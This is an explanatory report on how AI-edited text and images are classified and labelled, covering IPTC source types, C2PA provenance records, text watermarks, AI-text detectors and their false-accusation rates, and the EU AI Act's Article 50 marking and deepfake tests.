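Software can record some of this without relying on anyone's memory. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, maintains a vocabulary for a metadata field called "digital source type", which describes how a picture or other media file was made. There are separate values for an unaltered photograph from a digital camera, a picture that a generative model made from a prompt, and a picture that someone edited with a generative model. Other values cover edits that people make with ordinary tools, automatic corrections without generative AI, and composites of several elements.

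The value for generative edits covers filling a gap inside a picture and extending a picture beyond its edges, and Example B contains both. The vocabulary sorts pictures by technique, not by effect as the EU's first draft did, so the value doesn't record how much of the picture changed or whether the change mattered. A photograph with one generated paving stone would have the same value as a photograph with a generated crowd. If the editor had removed the van by hand, copying pieces of pavement from elsewhere in the picture, the result might look identical but have a different value.

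Recording a longer history of a file requires another standard, C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A C2PA record, or manifest, contains statements about the file, including a list of actions such as opening, cropping and editing. Each action can carry an IPTC source type. The manifest also contains a hash, a short code that software calculates from the file's contents and that changes if anyone alters the picture. The company or device that produces the manifest then signs it, including the hash.

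Suppose the camera, the editing program and the newspaper's website in example B all support C2PA, which is still unusual. The record would grow as follows:

1. The photographer takes the picture. The camera writes a manifest with the action "created" and the source type for a digital photograph. It calculates the picture's hash and signs the manifest.
2. The picture editor opens the file. The editing program checks the camera's signature and recalculates the hash to confirm that the picture is unchanged. It then starts a second manifest, stores the camera's manifest as part of the file's history and adds the action "opened".
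3. The editor removes the van. The program adds an edit with the source type for generative editing. It can also record which tool made the change and which area of the picture it affected, but these details are optional.
4. The editor extends the background on both sides. The program adds a second generative edit.
5. The editor exports the banner. The program calculates a new hash and signs the second manifest. The camera's hash no longer matches the picture, but the camera's manifest still documents the original.
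6. The newspaper puts the banner on its website and may add a third manifest with its own signature.

A reader with a checking tool could then see that a camera took the picture and that AI software edited it twice. If the program stored a small preview of the original, the reader could also see the van.

The signatures show who vouches for the history and that nobody has changed the file since the last signature, but not that the history is true or complete. A person could use a C2PA camera to photograph a fake picture on a screen and get a valid record of a genuine photograph. The record also does not show whether the van belonged to a plumber or to the police, which a reader would need to know to judge the edit.

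### What happens when the record is lost

Suppose someone now posts the banner on a social network. AI Central reports that most platforms strip embedded metadata during upload, and a screenshot has the same effect. The picture looks the same, but it has lost the camera's manifest, the records of the two edits, the source types and every signature. An unedited photograph would also arrive without a record, so a missing record is not evidence that a picture is either fake or genuine.

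A watermark can survive the upload. In the March draft, Bontcheva and colleagues described it as a backup for the metadata and wanted images, audio and video to carry an additional watermark that anyone could read. The additional watermark would have identified the company's detection tool and the lost metadata, so that someone could look up the content's history if a copy of the metadata existed elsewhere. According to Freshfields, the final Code made a public pointer to the detection tool one of several ways for companies to make their detectors work together. A watermark without a link to the stored record can show that an AI system worked on the banner, but it cannot restore the list of edits or the camera's record.

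The Code does protect metadata at an earlier point. IPTC (2026) quotes a commitment that AI companies will, where technically feasible, retain existing metadata markings when their systems transform a file. If the picture editor removed the van with one company's tool and extended the background with another's, the second tool should keep the first tool's mark. Signatories must also prohibit users from deliberately stripping metadata from AI-generated content. But in example B the metadata is most likely to be lost on the social network, and the commitment to retain markings does not bind a network that only carries the picture. The March draft asked deployers to work with platforms, on a best-effort basis, to preserve visible labels.

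Many files never had a dependable mark. AI Central cites an audit of 50 generative AI systems in which only eight had invisible watermarks. The audit predates the start of the EU's marking duty in August 2026, so the share may have risen since.

Records can also mislead when they work as designed. AI Central describes a Microsoft report, published in February 2026, on attacks that make authentic content appear synthetic or the reverse. A small AI edit is an easy way to make an authentic picture appear synthetic. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph of police violence could have an AI tool change a patch of sky and then point to the resulting AI mark. A full C2PA history would expose the trick by showing one minor edit to a camera original, but a mark that only indicates AI involvement would help the attacker.

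A fuller history can also be dangerous, because it may reveal when and where someone took a picture, or who took it. A photographer at a protest may be glad to lose the metadata on upload. WITNESS (2026), an organisation that supports people who document human rights abuses on video, complained that the March draft addressed privacy for watermarks but not for signed metadata, the main way to comply. It thought general data protection law was not sufficient.

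The first draft would have committed AI companies to offering a signed certificate for text without metadata. A user could download the certificate to prove that a particular system had produced or altered the text. The second draft only encouraged companies to offer one. The reporter in example A could keep such a certificate for the restructured article, but it would apply only to the text the model produced, so it would no longer match the article once she changed a sentence.

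### Two examples under six schemes

The table applies each scheme to the news article and the photograph as if both were within its scope. It does not apply the EU's exemption for text that a publisher has reviewed and takes responsibility for, and the STM row assumes the photograph appears in an academic paper. The first row uses the Mozilla Foundation report's four-stage scale, which runs from raw to fully synthetic.

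| Scheme | Article after polishing | Article after restructuring | Photograph without the van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's four stages | Minimally edited | Close to ultra-processed | Between minimally edited and ultra-processed |
| EU draft taxonomy, December 2025 | Neither category | AI-assisted | AI-assisted if the edits affect meaning or apparent authenticity |
| EU icons, June 2026 | No icon | Modified | Modified if the edits make it a deepfake |
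| STM | Language improvement | Writing or drafting | Illustrative image, or unclear if the photograph is evidence |
| IPTC source type | Edited with generative AI | Edited with generative AI | Edited with generative AI |
| C2PA record | One AI edit, if the file can hold a record | Two AI edits, if the file can hold a record | Camera original and two AI edits |

Only the IPTC row gives all three items the same classification. The vocabulary was designed for pictures and other media and doesn't fit articles well, but the result would be similar for two photographs, one with small generative edits and one with large ones. A picture desk can use the classification to check consistently whether anyone used generative AI, but a reader can't use it to judge whether the article is still the reporter's own writing.

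Restructuring changes the article's classification under both the EU schemes and STM's, but for different reasons. The EU's first draft gave rewriting as one example of AI having an impact on a text's content. Under STM's scheme, the author has moved from one activity to another, whether or not the content has changed. The classifications would differ if the model had altered only the figure for the pool's annual cost while polishing the article. STM would still classify this as language improvement, because the reporter had asked for nothing else. Under the EU's first draft, the article could have become AI-assisted, because a false figure changes the description of events.

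The photograph is harder to classify because several schemes depend on facts that are not in the file. The EU classification depends on what the van meant to people looking at the picture, and STM's depends on the picture's purpose. The photograph is an illustration if it decorates a paper about urban planning, but it is evidence if the paper counts parked vehicles, and removing a van then falsifies it. A real photograph used as evidence, with one van removed, does not fit neatly into any of three STM categories. The illustration category excludes images that represent research results, the chart category covers visualisations of data, and the example for the prohibited category is content without any basis in real data.

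Software can work out some of the coarser classifications from a detailed record. It could use the C2PA history to find the IPTC value and suggest the "modified" icon, because the file began as a camera original that AI then changed. It could not determine from that history whether removing the van changed the meaning, so a person would still have to make that part of the EU's decision. The article would usually have no such history, so an outsider would have to estimate from the text how much the model contributed.

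## Measuring how much of a text came from a model

Someone who has only the finished text can run it through a detector, a program that estimates from the wording whether a model was involved. Some detectors try to classify a text as human or AI, and some add a class for "AI-polished" text, which a person wrote and a model reworded. Others look for the place where a person stopped writing and a model took over, and others score how heavily a model edited the text.

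Texts collected from the web are of little use for training or testing a detector, because nobody knows how they were written. Researchers therefore make their own examples, usually by taking human texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and having models write or edit the rest. This means a detector's published accuracy is its accuracy on these constructed examples.

### Human or AI

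The simplest task is telling human texts from AI-generated ones. To train a detector for it, researchers collect human texts and have models write others on the same subjects. Other detectors need no labelled examples. They use a language model to calculate how predictable each word is, because AI-generated text tends to be more predictable than human text.

Both kinds of detector produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as AI. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, name the two error rates that users want to keep low. The false negative rate is the share of AI texts that the detector misses, and the false positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. With a lower threshold, the detector misses fewer AI texts but wrongly flags more human ones.

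Neither rate covers a human text that a model has polished. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, tested detectors on such texts. They took 300 human texts of six kinds, including blog posts, news and speeches, and had five models polish each one under eleven different instructions. Four instructions set the degree of polishing, from "extremely minor" to "major". The other seven told the model to change a set percentage of the words, from 1% to 75%. After discarding versions whose meaning had changed too much, they had about 15,000 samples, which they ran through 12 detectors.

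Most of the detectors flagged between 1% and 8% of the untouched human texts. Even extremely minor changes by an AI model raised these rates sharply. GLTR flagged 7% of the originals but 41% of the versions to which OpenAI's GPT-4o had made such changes. When Llama 2, an older model, made them, three commercial detectors flagged 32%, 43% and 65% of the texts. Detectors flagged texts polished by newer models less often on average, so two students who asked for the same corrections could get different detection results because they used different AI models.

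More AI polishing often made little difference to how many texts detectors flagged. One detector flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing. Another flagged 10.1% of texts when a model was asked to change 1% of the words, and 9.6% when it was asked to change 75%.

Saha and Feizi set each threshold for the highest overall accuracy, not for a low false positive rate, and the detectors they tested are now nearly two years old. Newer ones make far fewer mistakes on purely human text. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) describes a detector that reads images of pages from scientific papers. It caught over 90% of the passages written by leading models while flagging one human passage in 1,000. But even when set to flag only one human passage in 20,000, their detectors flagged between 17% and 42% of peer reviews that people had written and a model had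 polished. A detector that almost never flags untouched human writing can therefore still be unreliable on human writing that a model has polished.

### Human, AI-polished or AI-generated

Huang and colleagues then trained detectors with a third class for AI-polished text. To create correctly labelled examples of this class, they had a model rewrite human passages from old papers once each, with an instruction to improve fluency and clarity without changing the meaning. The detectors first classify a passage as purely human or not. If it isn't, they classify it as either polished or generated by a model.

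On ordinary prose, the version that reads plain text classified all the human passages correctly. It recognised 65% of the polished passages, mistook nearly all the rest for human writing, and classed only 0.1% as AI-generated. It also mistook 21% of the AI-generated passages for human writing. Most of its mistakes therefore favour the writer, as Huang and colleagues intended when they set the thresholds. The company GPTZero reports that its own commercial detector also puts 65% of polished documents in the polished class.

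AI-edited text is easy to mistake for human text partly because AI editing leaves different traces from AI generation. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared 14 measures of style in human, AI-generated and AI-edited texts. The generated texts had a more varied vocabulary than the human ones and used their words more evenly. Editing barely increased the variety and slightly reduced the evenness. Its main effect was to lower the share of content words, such as nouns and verbs, relative to words like "the" and "of". In a three-way classification, edited texts were mistaken for human ones far more often than for AI-generated ones.

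Huang and colleagues ran the three-class detector on hundreds of thousands of passages from arXiv, an online repository of research papers. It classified no more than 1.1% of the passages in any month as AI-polished, while the share it classified as AI-generated reached 31.1%. They suggest that people now use models for much more than polishing. Alternatively, real polishing may look different from a single rewrite with a single instruction, and the detector may put it in the wrong class. Nobody has the correct labels for these papers, so the result can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

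The researchers' own paper shows how complicated real use can be. According to its statement on AI use, they drafted most of the main text, had two models polish it and then revised it again. They wrote some other passages in Chinese and had the models translate them. None of this matches the examples of polishing that the detector was trained on.

### The boundary between human and AI passages

A text can also contain separate passages by a person and a model. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this kind of mixture, in which every word has one author, from text in which the contributions are entangled. There is a boundary to find if a reporter writes three paragraphs and a model adds a fourth, but not if the model paraphrases all three.

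Researchers make labelled data for boundary detection by joining human and AI passages, so they know where each one begins. *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Text Using Sentence-Level Segmentation* (Sai Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues, 2025) uses reviews that a person began and a model finished, and essays with up to five alternating human and AI passages. In training, each token is labelled 0 for human or 1 for AI. The system scores whole sequences of labels instead of judging each token separately, because neighbouring words usually have the same author. The paper reports better results than general detectors achieved when applied to one sentence at a time.

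People are poor at finding where the author of a text changes. In an earlier experiment that Sai Teja and colleagues cite, participants read texts with a single change and found the right place in only 23.4% of cases, though some training helped.

Even a perfect boundary detector would not help with the restructured swimming-pool article, which has no such boundary.

### Scores for the amount of editing

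Thai and colleagues designed EditLens for entangled text. They collected 303 editing instructions, such as "Make this more formal", and had models apply them to human-written texts. They then measured how much each edited version differed from its original. One of their measures is the distance between the two texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The distance is close to 0 when the texts mean nearly the same thing.

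Thai and colleagues convert this distance into a score from 0 to 1:

- A distance of 0.03 or less becomes a score of 0. They chose this cutoff by looking at edits and deciding which were too small to affect authorship.
- A distance of 0.15 or more becomes a score of 1, which they treat as fully AI-generated. This cutoff best separated the most heavily edited texts from texts that a model had written from scratch.
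- Between the cutoffs, the score is (distance − 0.03) ÷ 0.12, so a distance of 0.09 becomes 0.5.

EditLens learns to predict this score from the edited version alone, because users rarely have the original. On Saha and Feizi's polished texts, its scores correlated at 0.80 with the amount of text changed (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.62 for the best ordinary detector. When Thai and colleagues tested nine commands in the writing program Grammarly, EditLens gave the lowest scores to "Fix any mistakes" and the highest to "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed".

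With two thresholds, the score can also sort texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. EditLens was right 90% of the time on the researchers' own test set, compared with 75% for GPTZero. Most of the researchers work for Pangram, a company that sells detectors, but Shan and colleagues tested EditLens separately. The larger version of EditLens scored the AI-edited text higher than the human one in 97% of pairs. This test was not fully independent, because it used editing instructions from the EditLens project.

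Even an ideal version of EditLens could only estimate the average amount of change across all the originals a text might have come from. It would have to give two identical articles the same score, even if a model had corrected 20 words in one and written the other from rough notes.

*MixDetect* shows where a text was edited and how much. To create the correct labels, its developers line up the original and edited versions word by word. An unchanged word gets 0, an inserted word gets 1, and a replacement gets a value between 0 and 1 that depends on how much its meaning in context differs from that of the original word. Deleted words get no value. The method matches words in order, so a paragraph that a model moved but didn't change would probably count as new text.

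The detector then estimates the scope of the editing, which is the share of words affected, and its intensity, which is the average size of the change to those words. Multiplying the two gives a total score, but that score alone doesn't distinguish light edits across most of a text from heavy edits to a small part of it. If a model lightly altered 80% of the words, with an intensity of 0.25, the total is 0.2, the same as if it replaced 25% of the words with an intensity of 0.8.

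*MixDetect* ranked an edited word above an unedited one 88.5% of the time. It was much weaker at estimating the size of the change to an individual replaced word, with a correlation of only 0.38. It distinguished AI editing from human revision. On 86 essays that people had revised themselves, the average score was 0.011 both before and after revision, while AI-edited versions of the same essays averaged 0.594.

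Neither system measures accuracy. A wrong figure for the pool's annual cost would barely change the embedding and would count as one edited word.

### Unfamiliar subjects and models

A detector may do worse on kinds of text, or on models, that were missing from its training. Researchers often measure this with the macro-F1 score, which averages performance over all the classes and is 1 for a perfect detector. In three-class tests, EditLens scored 0.904 on material like its training data, 0.866 on emails and 0.850 on text from a model missing from its training. *MixDetect* scored 0.916, 0.865 and 0.893 respectively. These losses are moderate, but a smaller version of EditLens scored only 0.674 on the emails when the MixDetect team tested it.

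Other changes of subject reduce detection more. Huang and colleagues tested Pangram 4, a leading commercial detector whose makers report that it catches more than 99% of AI text. With its standard settings, it caught 69% of AI-written prose from mathematical papers and 32% of AI-written proofs. A smaller version of their own detector worked better with new models. Its detection rate for prose fell from 85% to 81% when its training data excluded text from the model that wrote the passages.

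Standard tests may also be too easy. Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) point out in *TSM-BENCH* that most of them use whole articles written by a model, while Wikipedia's editors use models for narrower tasks such as summarising. The output of these tasks tends to resemble human writing more closely.

### The choice of classes is a policy decision

Before training a detector, somebody has to decide what the right answer is for a human text that a model has polished. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoNUTS*, decided that it is human. They assembled about 316,000 peer reviews produced in six ways and sorted them into three classes:

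- "Human" contains reviews that people wrote, including those that a model polished or translated into Chinese and back.
- "Mix" contains human reviews from which a model removed redundant parts and to which it added criticisms the reviewer had missed.
- "AI" contains reviews that a model wrote, including those that a second model paraphrased to disguise their origin.

Chen and colleagues' classes follow a policy they cite from ACL, a computational linguistics association, which allows reviewers to use a model for polishing a review but not for its substance. Their training method adds an extra penalty for confusing "Human" with "AI", which they consider the most serious mistake. Their detector scored above 0.98 on their own test reviews, but that score measures only how well it reproduces their classes, not whether the classes are right.

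| Detector | Correct answer for a human text that a model polished |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Human |
| Huang and colleagues, three classes | AI-polished |
| Thai and colleagues | Human, AI-edited or fully AI-generated, depending on the distance from the original |
| *MixDetect* | A separate answer for each word |

Two detectors could therefore label the same polished review differently, one as "Human" and the other as "AI-polished", and both be correct. A developer can also change the policy after training. Because the polished class appeared rarely in real papers, Huang and colleagues merged it with the human class in their public demonstration, which now reports only AI-generated text as AI.

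Chen and colleagues assume that polishing doesn't change a text's substance. This is often true, but on that assumption the student essay whose argument a model reversed when asked to correct the grammar would still count as human. In *Beyond the Final Actor*, Li, Sheng and colleagues use four classes to distinguish human text that a model polished from AI text that someone disguised as human, because rules often treat the two differently. Even an accurate detector built for one institution's rules may be unsuitable for another's.

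### How many people a detector would wrongly accuse

Suppose an organisation receives 10,000 texts, each from a different person. Of these people, 7,000 wrote their text without AI, 2,000 wrote it and then had a model polish it, and 1,000 had a model generate it. The organisation allows polishing but accuses anyone whose text a detector flags as AI-generated.

The first row of the table uses GLTR's rates from Saha and Feizi's test, where it flagged about 7% of human texts and 41% of lightly polished ones. The 80% detection rate for generated texts in that row is an assumption. The other rows use the results of Huang and colleagues' three-class detector for plain text, first on prose from their own test set and then on difficult peer reviews from another research group.

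| Detector | Human texts flagged | Polished texts flagged | Generated texts flagged | People wrongly accused | Share of accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 490 | 820 | 800 | 1,310 | 62% |
| Three classes, familiar prose | 0 | 2 | 786 | 2 | 0.3% |
| Three classes, difficult reviews | 0 | 46 | 979 | 46 | 4% |

With the two-class detector, most accusations are wrong, and most of the people wrongly accused had used AI in a way the rules allowed. If the organisation banned polishing, the 820 flags on polished texts would become correct and wrong accusations would fall to 490, without any change to the detector.

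The share of accusations that are wrong depends on the mix of texts as much as on the error rates. If only 100 of the 10,000 texts were AI-generated and 7,900 were human, using the two-class detector would lead to 1,373 wrong accusations and 80 correct ones, so nearly 95% would be wrong.

The three-class figures look much better, but the zeros are uncertain. The test on difficult reviews included 468 human ones, and a detector that wrongly flags 0.2% of human reviews would have about a 39% chance of flagging none of them. At that rate, the organisation would accuse 14 more people. The polished texts are a bigger worry. Huang and colleagues' two-class detectors flagged 17% to 42% of polished reviews, so if the organisation used them, it would accuse between 340 and 840 people who had only polished their text.

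An organisation usually doesn't know its own mix of human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated texts. GPTZero expects to return the result "Lightly edited by AI" for 4.4% of the texts that users submit. However, Thai and colleagues cite a study of ChatGPT conversations in which about two thirds of writing requests were for changes to the user's own text.

### Watermarks in mixed text

A watermark avoids some of this guesswork because the model's provider puts the signal there on purpose. A simple version of the bias in word choice that Timewell (2026), a company column, describes works like this:

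1. Before the model chooses each token, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide its vocabulary into a favoured half and an unfavoured half. The division changes from one position to the next.
2. The model slightly raises the probability of the favoured tokens. If "big" and "large" would both fit, it chooses the favoured one more often.
3. A detector with the key works out the divisions again and counts the favoured tokens. In text without the watermark, about half should be favoured. A much larger share indicates that the model produced the text.

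Information Age reports that the watermark for Anthropic's model Claude will be a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID. SynthID's method of selecting words is more elaborate, but it also depends on a statistical pattern.

Suppose 60% of the tokens in a watermarked text are favoured. The table gives the probability that unmarked text would contain at least as many by chance.

| Text | Favoured tokens | Expected without a watermark | Probability by chance |
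|---|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens, unedited | 360 | 300 | Less than 1 in 1 million |
| 600 tokens, half replaced by a person | 330 | 300 | About 1 in 125 |
| 200 tokens, unedited | 120 | 100 | About 1 in 350 |
| 50 tokens, unedited | 30 | 25 | About 1 in 10 |

The watermark is harder to detect in short texts because small samples vary more by chance. Human editing also weakens it, since only about half of the words a person writes will happen to be favoured. The loss from editing is greater than the table shows because replacing one word also changes which words count as favoured after it.

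AI editing has the opposite effect, because it can add a watermark to an article that a person wrote. The pattern should be weak after light corrections, because a model that returns a reporter's sentence unchanged has no real choice between words and so cannot favour any. In the swimming-pool example, the restructured article would probably have a much clearer watermark than the polished one, but both could contain traces.

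The 200-token threshold in the EU's Code of Practice corresponds to about 150 English words. Above it, a watermark is enough for free-form text, as Freshfields explains, while other content usually needs a second layer of marking. A provider could use a stronger bias to make the watermark easier to detect in shorter texts, but the model would then choose worse words. The experts who drafted the Code asked for advice on this loss of quality, according to Diritto Bancario's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025). Search Engine Journal reports an expectation in the Code that the threshold will fall as the methods improve.

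The 200-token threshold applies to the length of the text a model outputs, not to the share the model wrote. A 600-word article returned with 20 corrections exceeds it, even though the model changed hardly anything. If the model instead rewrites the article one short paragraph at a time, it may replace every sentence without ever reaching the threshold.

### What a regulator could prove

A regulator with the right watermark detector and a long, lightly edited text could show that a particular company's model had probably processed it. The Code guarantees regulators free access to these detectors, according to Freshfields. But the watermark would not show that the model wrote the text. Claude's watermark, for example, can also appear on human writing that Claude only proofread or translated, according to Search Engine Journal.

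A missing watermark proves very little, because the text may be too short, a person may have edited it heavily, or it may come from a model without a watermark. Many models had none until recently. OpenAI did not announce text watermarking for ChatGPT in the EU until October 2026, according to Timewell. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission. The law firm PLMJ lists watermark detection in free-form text among the less reliable mechanisms under the Code.

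A high score from a detector that does not use a watermark is weaker evidence about a single text. If the detector has a very low false positive rate on similar writing, the score could show that the text is unlikely to be purely human. It could not show whether a model invented the content or reworded a person's draft, whether the meaning changed, or whether an editor checked the result. *MixDetect* warns against relying on its scores alone for decisions with serious consequences for an individual. According to Relevant Audience, the Pew Research Center similarly cautioned that the results of its survey of web pages describe rates across large collections and cannot be used to label a single document.

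A regulator could still use the scores to decide which publishers to ask for drafts. If the newspaper handed over the reporter's original text, the regulator could compare the two versions instead of estimating how much of it the model had changed.

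## The European Union's test: standard editing or substantial alteration

A regulator who compares the reporter's draft of the swimming-pool story with the published article can see every change the model made, but still needs a rule for deciding which changes matter. In the EU, that rule is Article 50 of the AI Act. The European Commission interprets it as depending mainly on whether AI changed the content's meaning, style or intent, with no set limit on AI's share of the words or pixels.

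### Marking by providers and labelling by deployers

Two of the four duties in Article 50 concern content. (The others are about chatbots and about systems that read people's emotions or sort them by physical traits.)

- Article 50(2) requires providers to mark images, audio, video and text that their systems generate or manipulate. The mark must be machine-readable, and the provider must also make a means of detecting it available.
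- Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

A deployer cannot rely on the provider's mark instead of a label, because readers cannot see the mark without a tool. One duty can also apply without the other. If someone makes a deepfake of her family for a Christmas card, the European Commission expects the provider to mark the picture, although she does not have to label it. Providers outside the EU must also mark content if they offer their systems there, and free and open-source systems are not exempt. Source code, image captions and single words need no mark.

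### Dates, fines and enforcement

Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported the marking rules taking effect that day. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists text watermarks for many models the company released before August, although on some the watermark is unreliable if a developer changes certain settings.

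Deployers had no extra time to comply. However, a deepfake made in July needs no label, while unreviewed text generated in July needs one if it is first published in September.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies. An AI company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a local newspaper with a turnover of €2 million could be fined up to €60,000. Authorities consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether it was intentional. They may reduce a fine if the company followed the Code of Practice.

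The European Commission's AI Office supervises providers whose systems run on their own general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most other companies. In example A, the AI Office might examine whether the model's provider should have marked the article, and a national authority might examine whether the newspaper should have labelled it.

Several of these authorities were slow to get started. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the European Commission which authority would act as their contact point, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese business news report. Germany's network regulator took on its central role only in July 2026, according to the press release *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt zentrale Rolle bei der Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* (2026). The procedure for fines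 by the AI Office was still a draft in October. Under the draft, the AI Office would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. No fine under Article 50 appears to have become public by early December.

### Mixed content and the two exceptions

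Mixed content counts as synthetic under point 59 of the guidelines, and the European Commission gives no minimum share for AI. One generated paragraph in a long human article could be enough to require a mark. Whether a mixed item needs one therefore depends almost entirely on two exceptions, which points 90 to 92 explain. (A third is for law enforcement.)

The standard-editing exception applies when a system helps prepare existing content for publication or distribution, for example by correcting grammar or adjusting the format. It does not cover generating new content. Editing stops being standard when it materially changes the content, affecting its "meaning, style or intent". The guidelines give structural changes as an example.

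The exception for insubstantial alterations applies if the system does not substantially alter the input or its semantics (what the input conveys). The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment that considers the format, the type of media and any effect on meaning, style or intent.

The exceptions overlap heavily, and the guidelines give one list of examples for both. They are still useful separately because an edit may qualify for only one. For example, software that widens a picture by adding new pixels at the edges seems to generate new content, which standard editing excludes, but it may not substantially alter what the picture shows.

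Both exceptions apply to each output separately. If a chatbot corrects the spelling in a user's letter and then writes another letter from a prompt, only the second letter needs a mark. A provider can't exempt a product by selling it as a proofreading tool, because the product may sometimes rewrite a text instead of correcting it.

The table groups the main examples in the guidelines.

| Type of change | No mark needed | Mark needed |
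|---|---|---|
| Wording | Grammar and spelling corrections, minor stylistic polishing, translation, transcription | Summaries; rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| People and objects in pictures | Removing dust spots or red-eye, blurring faces, deleting backgrounds | Replacing a face; adding or removing people or objects in a way that changes the meaning |
| Colour and light | Minor corrections, turning black and white into colour | Changing someone's skin colour; extreme changes that alter the meaning |
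| Size and framing | Minor cropping, rescaling, filling in pixels to fit a new shape | Composites that change how people or events appear |
| Sound | Removing noise without changing the meaning | Realistic speech in a specific person's voice |

Several entries in the last column include a condition about meaning, so the list does not settle every case. For example, removing a van from a street scene requires a mark if the removal changes the picture's meaning and substance.

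### Three hard pairs

**Translation and summary.** An AI translation of an article needs no mark, even though the model generates every word of it. A summary does need one, even if it consists mostly of sentences copied from the original. This distinction makes sense if the concern is meaning, because a good translation makes the same claims as the original, while a summary leaves some out, and people who read only the summary cannot tell what is missing.

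However, the guidelines do not limit the examples to good translations or misleading summaries. A translation that drops the word "not" reverses the meaning, so it appears to be exempt under the list but not under the definition of a substantial alteration. An accurate one-paragraph summary of a long report needs a mark even if it misleads nobody.

Minor stylistic polishing is exempt only if it does not change the text's style. Read literally, this is almost a contradiction, because polishing a clumsy sentence changes its style a little. The exemption must therefore depend on how much the style changes, but the guidelines do not specify how much is allowed.

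It is also unclear whether a change of style alone requires a mark. The definition of standard editing excludes material changes that affect meaning, style *or* intent, but the example of rewriting that needs a mark changes "style, structure and meaning". If a model turned a dry safety notice into a chatty one with the same instructions, the new version would need a mark under the definition but perhaps not under the example. The definition is probably the better guide, because the example is meant to illustrate it.

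Turning a black-and-white photograph into colour is exempt from marking, although the software has to guess nearly every colour. An extreme colour change that alters the picture's meaning needs a mark, even if the software only turns a blue sky orange to suggest a fire.

The exemption is reasonable for a family portrait, where little depends on the exact shade of a dress. It is harder to defend for a photograph of a soldier whose uniform colour would show which army he belonged to. Colourising software could also give someone the wrong skin tone. The guidelines require a mark for altering a person's skin colour, but do not specify whether guessing the colour from a black-and-white picture counts as altering it.

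Much of this reflects the principle that a change needs no mark if people who see only the result would understand the same things as people who saw the original. Translation and most colourising are therefore exempt, but summaries and misleading recolouring need a mark.

It doesn't explain everything. An accurate summary may leave readers with the same understanding of the main points, and a change of style can matter under the definition even when the facts stay the same. Style sometimes carries meaning. If a model makes an angry complaint polite, the recipient may not realise how angry the writer was. But a model can replace a plain style with an elegant one without misleading anybody.

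The examples make more sense as rules of thumb. The European Commission seems to have exempted these kinds of edit because they usually preserve meaning. This helps software developers, because it is easier to establish that a program is translating a text than that the translation is faithful. But it leaves a conflict when an exempt type of edit changes the meaning. The guidelines are not binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the matter authoritatively.

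### The deepfake test

A deployer's duty to label a picture, recording or video depends on a different test, the AI Act's definition of a deepfake. The definition has two main parts: the content must resemble something that exists, and it must falsely appear to be authentic or truthful.

The European Commission reads "existing" in the Act's definition of a deepfake to include anything that could plausibly exist. A realistic picture of an invented person can therefore be a deepfake, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not one. This reading serves the aim of preventing deception, but it stretches the Act's wording, since an invented person does not exist.

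Here, content is "authentic" if its source and the way it was made are what they appear to be, and "truthful" if what it shows is factually correct. An AI-generated "photograph" of a real handshake could show the event accurately and still be a deepfake, because it appears to have been taken with a camera.

The assessment covers the content as a whole, including its message and where people will see it. Whether the deployer meant to deceive anyone does not matter. If the deployer can foresee that children or older people with little knowledge of AI will see the content, it may be enough that those viewers would be misled, because the standard is not an average viewer. The assessment also depends on what viewers expect. Documentary viewers expect real places and events, but cinema audiences do not expect the prairie behind an actor to be real, so a generated one does not make the film a deepfake.

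Under point 116, changes to insignificant details may have so little effect on how people judge the content that it does not become a deepfake. Examples include adjusting the lighting, reducing noise and removing a passer-by from the background. Whether an edit is insignificant depends on the context, and the guidelines treat advertisements and news pictures differently.

### An advertisement and a news photograph

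Imagine a street photograph with a car in the foreground and a van parked illegally behind it. An AI tool removes the van and makes the car's paint look glossier than it is.

Suppose a car manufacturer uses the picture in an advertisement. Removing the van is unlikely to matter, because the European Commission considers that background changes made for clearly aesthetic reasons usually have little effect on how people judge an advertisement. Even a fully generated background needs no label if it doesn't mislead people about the car. The glossier paint is a bigger problem, because under the guidelines, AI images that make a product look better than it is count as deepfakes.

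If a newspaper uses the same picture with a report on illegal parking, the missing van becomes important, while the shine on the paint hardly matters. According to the guidelines, substantial AI editing of background details in news images may harm viewers' perception of the images' authenticity and truthfulness if it goes beyond standard technical and editorial practice.

The difference is that buyers use the picture to find out what the car looks like, while newspaper readers use it to find out what was happening on the street. An edit to the newspaper's picture is also less likely to require a label if news photographers commonly accept that kind of edit.

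The marking test and the deepfake test can give different answers for the same picture. If the manufacturer's tool generated an entirely new background, the provider would probably have to mark the picture, because the tool had added new content, but the manufacturer might not have to label it. A colourised photograph from 1910 needs no mark, but a museum that presented it as an original colour photograph might have to label it, because the picture would falsely appear authentic.

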